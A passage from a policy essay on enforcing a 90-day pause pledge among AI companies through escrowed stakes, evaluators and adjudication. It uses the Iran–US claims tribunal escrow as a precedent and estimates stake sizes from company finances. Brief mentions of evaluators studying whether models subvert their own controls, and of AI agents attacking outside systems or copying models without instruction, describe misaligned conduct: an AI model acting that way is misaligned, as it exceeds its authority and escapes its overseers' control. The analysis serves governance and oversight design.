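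The second escrow, the Security Account, lasted much longer. The United States agreed to end American companies' lawsuits against Iran and lift the court orders some had obtained over its property. In return, Iran accepted a tribunal in The Hague and set money aside to pay the tribunal's awards. The Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000) sets out the terms. In August 1981 the United States transferred another $2.038 billion of Iranian assets to the N.V. Settlement Bank of the Netherlands, which put $1 billion in the account and sent Iran the rest. Until the Tribunal's president certified that Iran had paid every award, Iran had to top up the account promptly whenever the balance fell below $500 million.

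Under the arrangement, separate bodies held the money and decided the claims. The Settlement Bank held the money in the name of Algeria's central bank, which acted as escrow agent. Nine arbitrators, three from each side and three from other countries, ruled on the claims. According to the Dutch treaty text on Overheid.nl, the Settlement Bank and the Dutch central bank were immune from jurisdiction when they performed these tasks, so a losing party could not easily tie up the money by suing them. Private companies cannot give their custodian that immunity by contract.

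Small gaps in the rules for the security account led to early disputes, which the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal had to settle in *Case A/1* (1982). One was about the interest, which the Tribunal let Iran use to top up the account. The AI companies could avoid such disputes by agreeing in advance on interest, fees and who compensates the custodian if somebody sues it.

The account worked for more than a decade. John Kerry, then US Secretary of State, said the Tribunal resolved about 4,700 private American claims in its first 20 years, leading to payments of more than $2.5 billion (Daily Sabah, 2016). That is over twice the account's opening balance, so Iran's top-ups mattered a great deal.

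In November 1992 some large awards reduced the balance to about $253.6 million, and Iran stopped refilling the account. The United States complained to the Tribunal in 1993. The Tribunal (1996) recorded a settlement in which the two governments moved the money left in one of the Bank of England accounts to the Security Account, but the balance stayed below the minimum.

Iran argued that the account existed only to pay claims and that the private claims still pending came to no more than $62 million before interest. It also pointed to lower oil prices and its long war with Iraq. The United States replied that a fixed minimum meant nobody had to estimate what the pending claims were worth. In December 2000 the Tribunal held that Iran had been in breach since 1992. It reasoned that the two governments could have written a guarantee that shrank as Iran paid its debts, but had chosen a fixed minimum.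 It did not order Iran to pay, because it expected Iran to comply.

Iran still added no money. In *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004), the Tribunal went as far as "requesting" a top-up, acknowledged that it had no power to enforce its decisions, and refused to suspend Iran's own claims in the meantime. By then, nearly 12 years had passed since the balance fell below the minimum, and, according to Iran, no private American claim remained unpaid.

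The Tribunal could pay awards from money in the account without Iran's help, but it could not make Iran put more in. AI companies that plan to add to their stakes over time would face the same problem. They could let the custodian draw each top-up from shares it already holds, or agree that a missed top-up lets the other members stop waiting immediately.

The account is a weaker precedent for deterrence because it secured debts and did not punish misconduct. Also, only Iran paid into it, from assets that the United States had already frozen. The AI companies' money is not frozen, so they would have to pay in voluntarily.

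### Evaluators inside the companies

The Tribunal heard evidence from both sides over many years, but enforcing a 90-day wait requires someone who can find the facts within weeks. The obvious candidates are the outside evaluators who began working inside AI companies in late 2026. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access much like an employee's. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own results. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic also says evaluators should own no equity in the company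 they evaluate.

OpenAI announced a narrower programme a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each work within an agreed scope. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or controls, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo also secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and covers OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

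Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that OpenAI had not met Altman's commitment. There was no agreed way to decide whether this shortfall counted as a breach.

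METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of what evaluators can learn. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

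In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. This is a reasonable compromise for a public report, but in a dispute A could not defend itself against a case it wasn't allowed to read, and B, C and D would have little reason to accept an acquittal based on secret evidence. The adjudicator should therefore see all the evidence, and the parties' outside lawyers could see it too if they promised not to show their clients, as is common in trade secret lawsuits.

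### What the evaluators would need to see

Testing A's finished model would not reveal how A had used it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that safety tests just before release miss what happens during training and internal use. To check the 90-day wait, the evaluators would first have to know when A finished the model, because A could delay the start of the wait by calling the model unfinished while its researchers used it.

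They would then need records of every copy of the model, who ran it and on which computers. They would have to compare those records with A's total computing use, since an unexplained block of chip time may be the only sign of a hidden project. They would also need access to the successor's code and training data, because A could have its new model write the training examples without giving it access to the code. And they would have to look for transfers to outside developers, including any made through the licensing loophole discussed earlier.

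All of this would also have to happen at B, C and D, because A's promise binds it only while the others keep theirs. METR has some experience of working with several companies at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it wrote each participant a private report, and the participants approved what non-public information could appear in the public report. A shared fact-finder would need strict rules against passing technical secrets between companies, which also matters under competition law.

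### If a finding cost billions

If one unit in the worked example were $1 billion, a finding against A would cost it $12 billion. Six evaluators with desks in A's office would then face a kind of pressure that no current programme has tested.

Employees would probably talk less freely to people whose findings could make their company forfeit its deposit. American aviation deals with a similar problem by separating learning from blame. Pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA rather than to the aviation regulator, and lawyers cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in damages suits. AI companies could have one team study safety and another check compliance with the pledge, so that an engineer could describe a worrying experiment without helping to forfeit the deposit.

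A could also end the evaluators' access just as they found a problem. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke, too few staff, and social ties that would disqualify an accountant from an audit. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These objections seem too harsh for a voluntary safety review, where some access is much better than none, but they are hard to dismiss when billions of dollars depend on a finding. The contract should treat blocking the evaluators as a breach, and the four companies should pay the fact-finder's whole budget in advance so that no member can cut its funding.

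The evaluators would need protection from lawsuits over honest mistakes, and a ban on taking jobs at any of the four companies for a year or two afterwards. As adjudicators, they would also have to reach a yes or no, whereas METR's conclusions use words such as "plausible" and "likely", which are right for research. The companies should specify how sure the adjudicator must be before A loses its deposit.

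### Rivals that own parts of one another

Some of the companies that would accuse or judge one another also invest in one another. The New York Times reported in March 2025, citing court filings, that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, could own no more than 15%, and had no voting rights or board seats. Microsoft said in October 2025 that it held roughly 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured. Anthropic and OpenAI have both raised a lot of money since, so these percentages have probably changed. In November 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion, which gives Microsoft an interest in two rival developers.

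Suppose B owns 14% of A and A forfeits 12. B's holding then loses about 1.7. If B receives a third of the money, it still gains 2.3. If the money goes to a charity, B loses 1.7 by reporting A, or about 3.2 if it owns 27%, and also gives up its share of whatever A gained by cheating. B still has a competitive reason to complain, but a weaker one than C or D, which own none of A. Paying a charity therefore removes the reward for false accusations but may leave an investor with a reason to keep quiet.

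The companies could reduce the problem by disclosing their holdings every year and barring any member that owns more than, say, 5% of the accused company from helping to choose the adjudicator. The ban on evaluators holding equity should also cover shares in such investors. An evaluator with no Anthropic shares but a large holding in Alphabet, Google's parent, would still have a financial interest in Anthropic.

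An AI company's investors may also be its suppliers. Anthropic rents computing power from Google, one of its investors, and Google's records could show the fact-finder how much Anthropic actually used. Google's cloud staff would have to send those records to the fact-finder without sharing them with the people who build Google's own models.

### Vague wording, emergencies and disputed measurements

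Even an honest, well-informed panel can misjudge whether a pledge was broken. A promise not to use a new model "to help build" its successor could cover an engineer who asks the model to explain an error message. It could also cover safety testing, since what A learns from the tests may improve the next model. A strict reading would punish companies that tried to comply, while a loose one would let A label most of its research as safety work. A could also avoid triggering the wait by releasing five slightly better models instead of one much stronger one. The companies could reduce these problems by listing permitted uses and comparing each new model with the one that triggered the last wait.

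Software agents make the wording even harder. If one of A's agents copied the new model into a research project without being told to, much as OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems, A would gain the same advantage as if it had cheated deliberately. If such accidents were excused, A would have less reason to supervise its agents carefully, so the companies might be better off charging a smaller penalty for accidents that A reports within a day or two.

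Emergencies cause a different kind of false alarm. Suppose hackers break into A's training systems during the wait, and the new model is the best tool for finding the flaw they used. A would have to choose between leaving the flaw open and risking 12. The contract could allow emergency use if A notified the adjudicator within 24 hours, let the evaluators watch and extended its wait by the number of days it used the model. Without the extension, A would have a reason to invent or exaggerate emergencies.

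Measurements can be just as contentious. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered it plausible in the private version of its report that it had passed that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

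According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If a pledge had required a company to pause once its progress doubled, or else forfeit a bond, the choice of method would have determined who got the money. Requiring the whole interval to lie above 2 would make false alarms rare, but a company whose true figure was 2.7 could carry on without pausing. Fixing the method in advance would prevent that dispute, but it would also tell each company exactly which number to keep down.

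## How large the stake would have to be

In the worked example, the smallest stake that deterred a breach was (G − L)/(p − q), or about 10.7 units, but the units had no dollar value. Converting them to dollars requires an estimate of G, the gain from cheating, which no company publishes. The estimates below combine the companies' finances with assumptions, which readers can change to recalculate the stake.

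### What the companies are worth and how much cash they hold

Anthropic has disclosed the most, because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It priced them at $83 each (Anthropic 2026), which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic 2026). The market was already falling. The Nasdaq index lost 17.9% and Nvidia 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey 2026).

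Anthropic's shares dropped more than 10% on their second day, and the following week they touched $73.85, a market value of about $1.3 trillion. By 3 December they had reached $122.14, and ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) put the company's value near $2.2 trillion. Any estimate based on market value could therefore have changed by more than half within two weeks. The calculations below use $2 trillion.

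Anthropic's revenue is a little steadier. *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company took in $17 billion between July and September, up 47% from the previous quarter, when revenue grew 144%. Investors disagree widely about future growth. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) projected revenue of about $82 billion for next year if the slowdown continued and at least $193 billion at earlier growth rates. The lower figure already looks low, since Anthropic's sales were running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October.

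OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the same quarter, up nearly 50%, and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, had revenue of $14.6 billion, including $7.6 billion from AI, some of it from leasing computers to others (Gerut, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, 2026). Alphabet and Meta are much larger businesses that mostly sell advertising. In 2025 Alphabet had revenue of about $403 billion and Meta about $201 billion. At the end of that year they were worth roughly $3.8 trillion and $1.7 trillion.

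All five spend heavily on computing. Anthropic's computing cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $11.6 billion (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). An S-1 is the document a company files before listing its shares in the United States. OpenAI's costs were $34 billion in 2025, and close to half went to Microsoft, its largest computing supplier. Early in 2026, Alphabet forecast capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year and Meta forecast $115 billion to $135 billion, mostly for data centres and the machines inside them.

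Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its listing, according to Tully. The share sale raised about $92 billion and a concurrent private sale another $26 billion, so Anthropic should have around $240 billion, minus fees and its spending since then. OpenAI had more than $130 billion at the end of September, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026), which summarises reports in larger newspapers.

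### Two estimates of the gain from cheating

Suppose company A has Anthropic's finances, chosen because they are the most detailed. This choice implies nothing about whether Anthropic would cheat. Suppose also that A breaks its 90-day pledge on the first day and gets its next model three months early.

One estimate of the gain starts from revenue. If A's business runs three months ahead, it earns in each quarter what it would otherwise have earned in the next. Anthropic's revenue rose by about $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, so at that rate A would earn an extra $5.4 billion in each quarter that the lead lasts. Computing takes about half of revenue, which leaves about $2.7 billion. A lead that lasts one quarter would therefore be worth $2.7 billion, and one that lasts a year would be worth $10.8 billion. If growth returned to 144% a quarter, the quarterly increase would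 be $24.5 billion, and a lead that lasts a year would be worth about $49 billion.

Half may be too generous. Anthropic took a $5 billion charge in the third quarter because it had to buy computing at short notice, and a company that cheats its way to a better model might face a similar charge. The gain can also be close to zero, because a company can release a new model early and still sell no more than before. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, attributes this largely to the disappointing reception of its newest model.

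The other estimate starts from the company's value. Part of the $2 trillion that investors think A is worth depends on A being first to a decisive advance. The gain from a breach is that part multiplied by the increase in A's chance of being first. If a quarter of A's value depends on being first, that part is $500 billion, and a breach that raises A's chance by ten percentage points is worth $50 billion.

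The table applies the formula to both estimates. As in the worked example, p is 0.8, q is 0.05 and L is a fifth of G, so the stake must be about 7% larger than the gain. The last column shows how much the pact must be worth to an honest member, allowing for false alarms and for the net cost, at 6% a year, of tying up the stake for five months. All sums are in billions of dollars.

| Assumption | Gain from cheating | Smallest stake that deters | What the pact must be worth to each member |
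|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue: the lead lasts one quarter | 2.7 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Revenue: the lead lasts a year | 10.8 | 11.5 | 0.9 |
| Revenue: the lead lasts a year and growth returns to 144% | 49 | 52 | 3.9 |
| Value: 10% depends on being first, and the chance rises by 5 points | 10 | 10.7 | 0.8 |
| Value: 25% depends on being first, and the chance rises by 10 points | 50 | 53 | 4.0 |
| Value: 50% depends on being first, and the chance rises by 20 points | 200 | 213 | 16 |

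The two methods agree at about $10 billion and again at about $50 billion, but this doesn't confirm either figure, because different assumptions would have made them disagree. The percentages in the last three rows are guesses. At the lowest share price of late November, the $53 billion stake would have been about $36 billion.

Stakes of $10.7 billion, $53 billion and $213 billion can serve as the low, middle and high cases. The next table compares each with the five companies' cash, assuming that every member of the pact must put up the same amount.

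| Company and date | Cash ($ billion) | Low stake | Middle stake | High stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, after its listing | about 240 | 4% | 22% | 89% |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | over 130 | 8% | 41% | 164% |
| Alphabet, end of 2025 | 127 | 8% | 42% | 168% |
| Meta, end of 2025 | 82 | 13% | 65% | 260% |
| SpaceX, raised by its listing alone | 86 | 12% | 62% | 247% |

All five could post the low stake without much trouble. The middle stake would strain their finances, especially at companies that have already committed their money to suppliers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) lists $900.9 billion in commitments by Anthropic, nearly all for computing, of which the company expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year, so putting $53 billion in escrow for five months would tie up about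 half a year's payments. Alphabet and Meta could raise the money more easily than the table suggests, because they can borrow against very profitable advertising businesses. Hardly any company could post the high stake in cash.

### Sums that companies already put at risk

Even the low stake would exceed any of the well-known merger termination fees. When regulators blocked AT&T's purchase of T-Mobile USA in 2011, AT&T gave up cash and radio spectrum worth about $4 billion. In December 2025 Netflix promised Warner Bros. Discovery $5.8 billion if regulators stopped their deal, and Paramount, which outbid Netflix two months later, promised $7 billion.

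The stakes look more ordinary compared with the size of the companies. The middle stake is about 2.7% of A's assumed value, not far above the 2% that the Delaware Supreme Court accepted in Bell Atlantic's case. Boards do sign contracts like this, but usually to buy another company, whereas A's board would be risking the money so that A could go more slowly.

The maximum fines under AI law are mostly smaller. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For banned uses of AI, the ceiling is 7%. Three percent of 2025 revenue is about $12 billion for Alphabet, $6 billion for Meta and $0.4 billion for OpenAI. A fine based on last year's revenue deters fast-growing companies least, and they also have the most to gain from a lead.

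California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, is much weaker. A large developer that breaks its own published safety framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If A wrote the 90-day wait into its framework, using its model early would already carry a legal risk, but the low stake is more than 10,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation.

### The argument that no sum is enough

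Sceptics can argue that financial penalties would not deter cheating. The first company to build AI that improves itself might gain trillions, after which it would hardly notice losing a deposit. A company desperate enough to cheat may also have no money to lose.

The claim about vast gains is the hardest to dismiss. If the winner of the race captured $20 trillion and a breach raised A's chance of winning by five percentage points, the expected gain would be $1 trillion, more than any company's cash. Some people in the industry appear to think in these terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's business will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. In the updated filing, Anthropic also says it expects its models to soon accelerate AI development "dramatically".

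But the stake only has to match what the breach adds to A's expected winnings. With the same p, q and L, a deposit of $240 billion deters gains of up to about $225 billion. In a race for $20 trillion, that would deter a breach that raised A's chance of winning by up to about one percentage point. OpenAI's $130 billion would be enough for an increase of up to about 0.6 points.

Nobody knows how much a three-month breach would raise a company's chance of winning. The recent record suggests that a short lead is not worth much, because OpenAI fell behind Anthropic by some measures in 2026, regained momentum by the autumn, and then stalled again. Winning customers who can switch models in an afternoon also brings little long-term benefit. But people still did much of the research during that period, so the record may be a poor guide to what happens once a model can do most of it alone. If A believed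 that its new model would start rapid self-improvement, a deposit would probably not stop A from breaching the pledge.

The stake could still deter A even if a winner wouldn't miss the money, because the adjudicator would probably rule before A knew whether it had won. Suppose A wins the race 30% of the time even after cheating, and cares only a tenth as much about each dollar if it wins. On average, it then values each dollar of the stake at 73 cents (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1). The middle stake would have to rise from $53 billion to about $73 billion, which is expensive but not impossible.

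If dollars mean little to a winner, the extra dollars it wins by cheating also mean little, so A has less reason to cheat. The sceptic's case holds only if A wants something else, such as power, fame, or the chance to build the technology itself because it trusts nobody else to do so safely. Some executives may well think like this. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. People who will sacrifice money for a mission are more likely to keep a safety pledge, but they might also sacrifice a deposit if they decided the mission required breaking the pledge.

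The third difficulty is that A may not be able to pay what it owes. In a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell showed that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause take too little care, because they can lose no more than their own assets. If A owed $53 billion under the contract but had only $20 billion, its expected loss from the stake would be 0.75 × $20 billion, or $15 billion, against a net gain of $40 billion, and raising the sum in the contract would not change this.

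OpenAI is closer to this position than the other companies, but still far from it. It had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter and has had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. At that rate its $130 billion would last almost three years, or about 20 months if it put $53 billion in escrow.

Anyone who won agreed damages from a company that later failed would also have to compete with its suppliers for its remaining assets. About 70% of the $630 billion in computing contracts that Tully counted in Anthropic's filing are non-cancellable. Escrow removes this problem after signing, but a company that can't afford the deposit can't join, and the others may most need restraint from a struggling developer with little to lose. A surety could lend its credit to such a company, though the middle stake is more than twice the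 largest federal limit for a single bond.

These are good reasons to doubt that money alone could hold back a company about to win everything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes a similar view of lawsuits over harm from AI, calling liability a vital tool that "cannot do the job on its own". These reasons are much weaker when the pledge lasts only a few weeks.

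### Why a short pledge needs a smaller stake

The stake needed depends more on how much one breach would add to a company's value than on its total value. If a 90-day lead that lasts a year is worth an estimated $10.8 billion, each day of the lead is worth about $0.12 billion. If the evaluators notice the breach after a week and A has to stop, it gains about $0.84 billion, so a stake of $0.9 billion is enough. Other losses would reduce the stake needed. If B, C and D responded by ending their own waits and A lost half of its gain, the stake could fall to about $0.56 billion.

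These figures assume that the gain builds up evenly, which may be wrong, and that the evaluators notice a breach quickly. A company has less time to profit from breaking a narrow promise about which computers may run the new model, so that promise may need a much smaller stake than a broad one that lasts as long.

Anthropic's decision on 30 November 2026 to delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks gives some idea of what small steps cost and achieve. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Much of the difference is probably because smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues in the meantime and rivals have made no matching promise.

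Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day the six-week delay was announced, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The shares had already been rising, and a single day's price can't show what investors thought of the delay, so the rise is only weak evidence that a delay of that length is not ruinous.

If the delay shortened Anthropic's lead by two and a half days, breaking a promise to delay would gain it about $0.3 billion, and a stake of about $0.32 billion would secure the promise. But the forecasters were estimating how long dangerous capabilities would be delayed, not how much of its lead Anthropic would lose. If its rivals keep training, it could lose as much as six weeks. On the same assumptions, breaking the promise would then be worth about $5 billion, and the stake would have to be $5.4 billion.

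A company that delays alone may therefore bear the losses of a six-week delay while postponing dangerous capabilities by only a few days. This is the best argument for making such pledges conditional. If all four companies delayed their training runs by six weeks, none would lose ground to the others, and dangerous capabilities would probably arrive later than if only one delayed. How much later is unclear, because each company could continue with smaller experiments.

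It also means that the pledges that are cheapest to secure may achieve the least, because a promise that nobody gains much by breaking often changes little when everybody keeps it. There are exceptions, such as a promise to let evaluators see computer logs, which is a small burden for a company and makes every other promise easier to check. A small bonded delay could also be a useful trial run, to show the companies whether their adjudicator worked with $0.3 billion at risk instead of $53 billion.

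### Ways to raise the stake

If the companies wanted to secure a longer pledge, they would need a stake that grows with the temptation, as a deposit of shares does. Suppose A deposits a fraction s of its shares and V is its value before the breach. Cheating costs it ps(V + G) on average, and a false alarm costs an honest A qsV, so the deposit deters if

s ≥ (G − L)/(pG + (p − q)V)

With V at $2 trillion, a gain of $50 billion requires a deposit of 2.6% of the shares, and a gain of $200 billion requires 9.6%. A could deposit these without using its cash. If cheating would double A's value, it would need to deposit about 52%, and the fraction approaches 100% as the gain grows. Shares can therefore cover much larger gains than cash can, but the gains they can cover are still limited.

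Depositing so many shares would raise questions about control, which non-voting stock might help resolve. Anthropic's Class N shares have the same economic rights as its ordinary shares but normally no vote, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A custodian could hold shares like these without gaining any say over the company. They generally become voting shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated third party, so whoever received a forfeited deposit might have to accept limits on selling it.

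Shares also fall when the whole market does. A deposit of Nvidia shares made on 6 October would have lost almost half its value by 20 November, whatever Nvidia had done. The temptation to break a pledge might shrink too, since a lead in AI is worth less when investors have lost confidence in AI, but the companies would be unwise to rely on this. It would be safer to set a minimum dollar value for the deposit and top it up automatically from shares that the custodian already holds.

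Pledging executives' own shares could reduce the stake needed, because the loss would fall on the few people who decide whether to cheat. At Anthropic, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no economic rights, so control does not depend on how much of Anthropic's value the founders own. An executive who owns 1% of A gets about 1% of its gain. If A gains $50 billion, a personal stake of $0.53 billion would balance the executive's part, compared with $53 billion for the whole company.

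This is probably the cheapest way to influence the decision, but the company could quietly promise to compensate its executives, so the contract would have to forbid that. An executive who also wanted fame or power would need to risk more. The penalty for a false alarm would fall on a person instead of a company with billions to spare, and many executives would refuse to sign. Executives might also avoid learning what their engineers were doing, unless they had to forfeit their shares for any breach during their tenure.

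A stake could instead rise with revenue, as the EU's fines do. If the stake were 13% of annual revenue, A would owe about $10.5 billion at Anthropic's sales rate in October, but would have owed less than $0.8 billion a year earlier, when Anthropic's quarterly revenue was about $1.5 billion. The rule would need little renegotiation, but early use of a model in research brings in no revenue at first, so A's stake would stay the same while the temptation to break the pledge grew. The companies would also have to agree on how to count revenue, which Anthropic and OpenAI have historically done differently.

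Replacing one large forfeit with many small ones would reduce the money each company has to tie up. Splitting a 90-day wait into 13 weeks divides a gain of $10.8 billion into weekly gains of about $0.83 billion, each needing a stake of about $0.89 billion. A could leave that stake with the custodian and reuse it each week it passed inspection, instead of depositing $11.5 billion at the start. This works only if the adjudicator can settle each week's result almost at once and a breach frees the others from waiting, so that A cannot keep cheating after losing just one small stake.

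False alarms are harder to deal with. If the adjudicator has a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest company each week, that company expects to lose $0.58 billion over the 13 weeks, the same as with one large stake and a single 5% risk, but it has about a 49% chance of at least one false alarm. If any single finding released the other companies, the pact would have almost an even chance of collapsing even if every company kept its word. The contract could let A pay for one disputed week and carry on, and release the others only after a second finding or a clear, deliberate breach.
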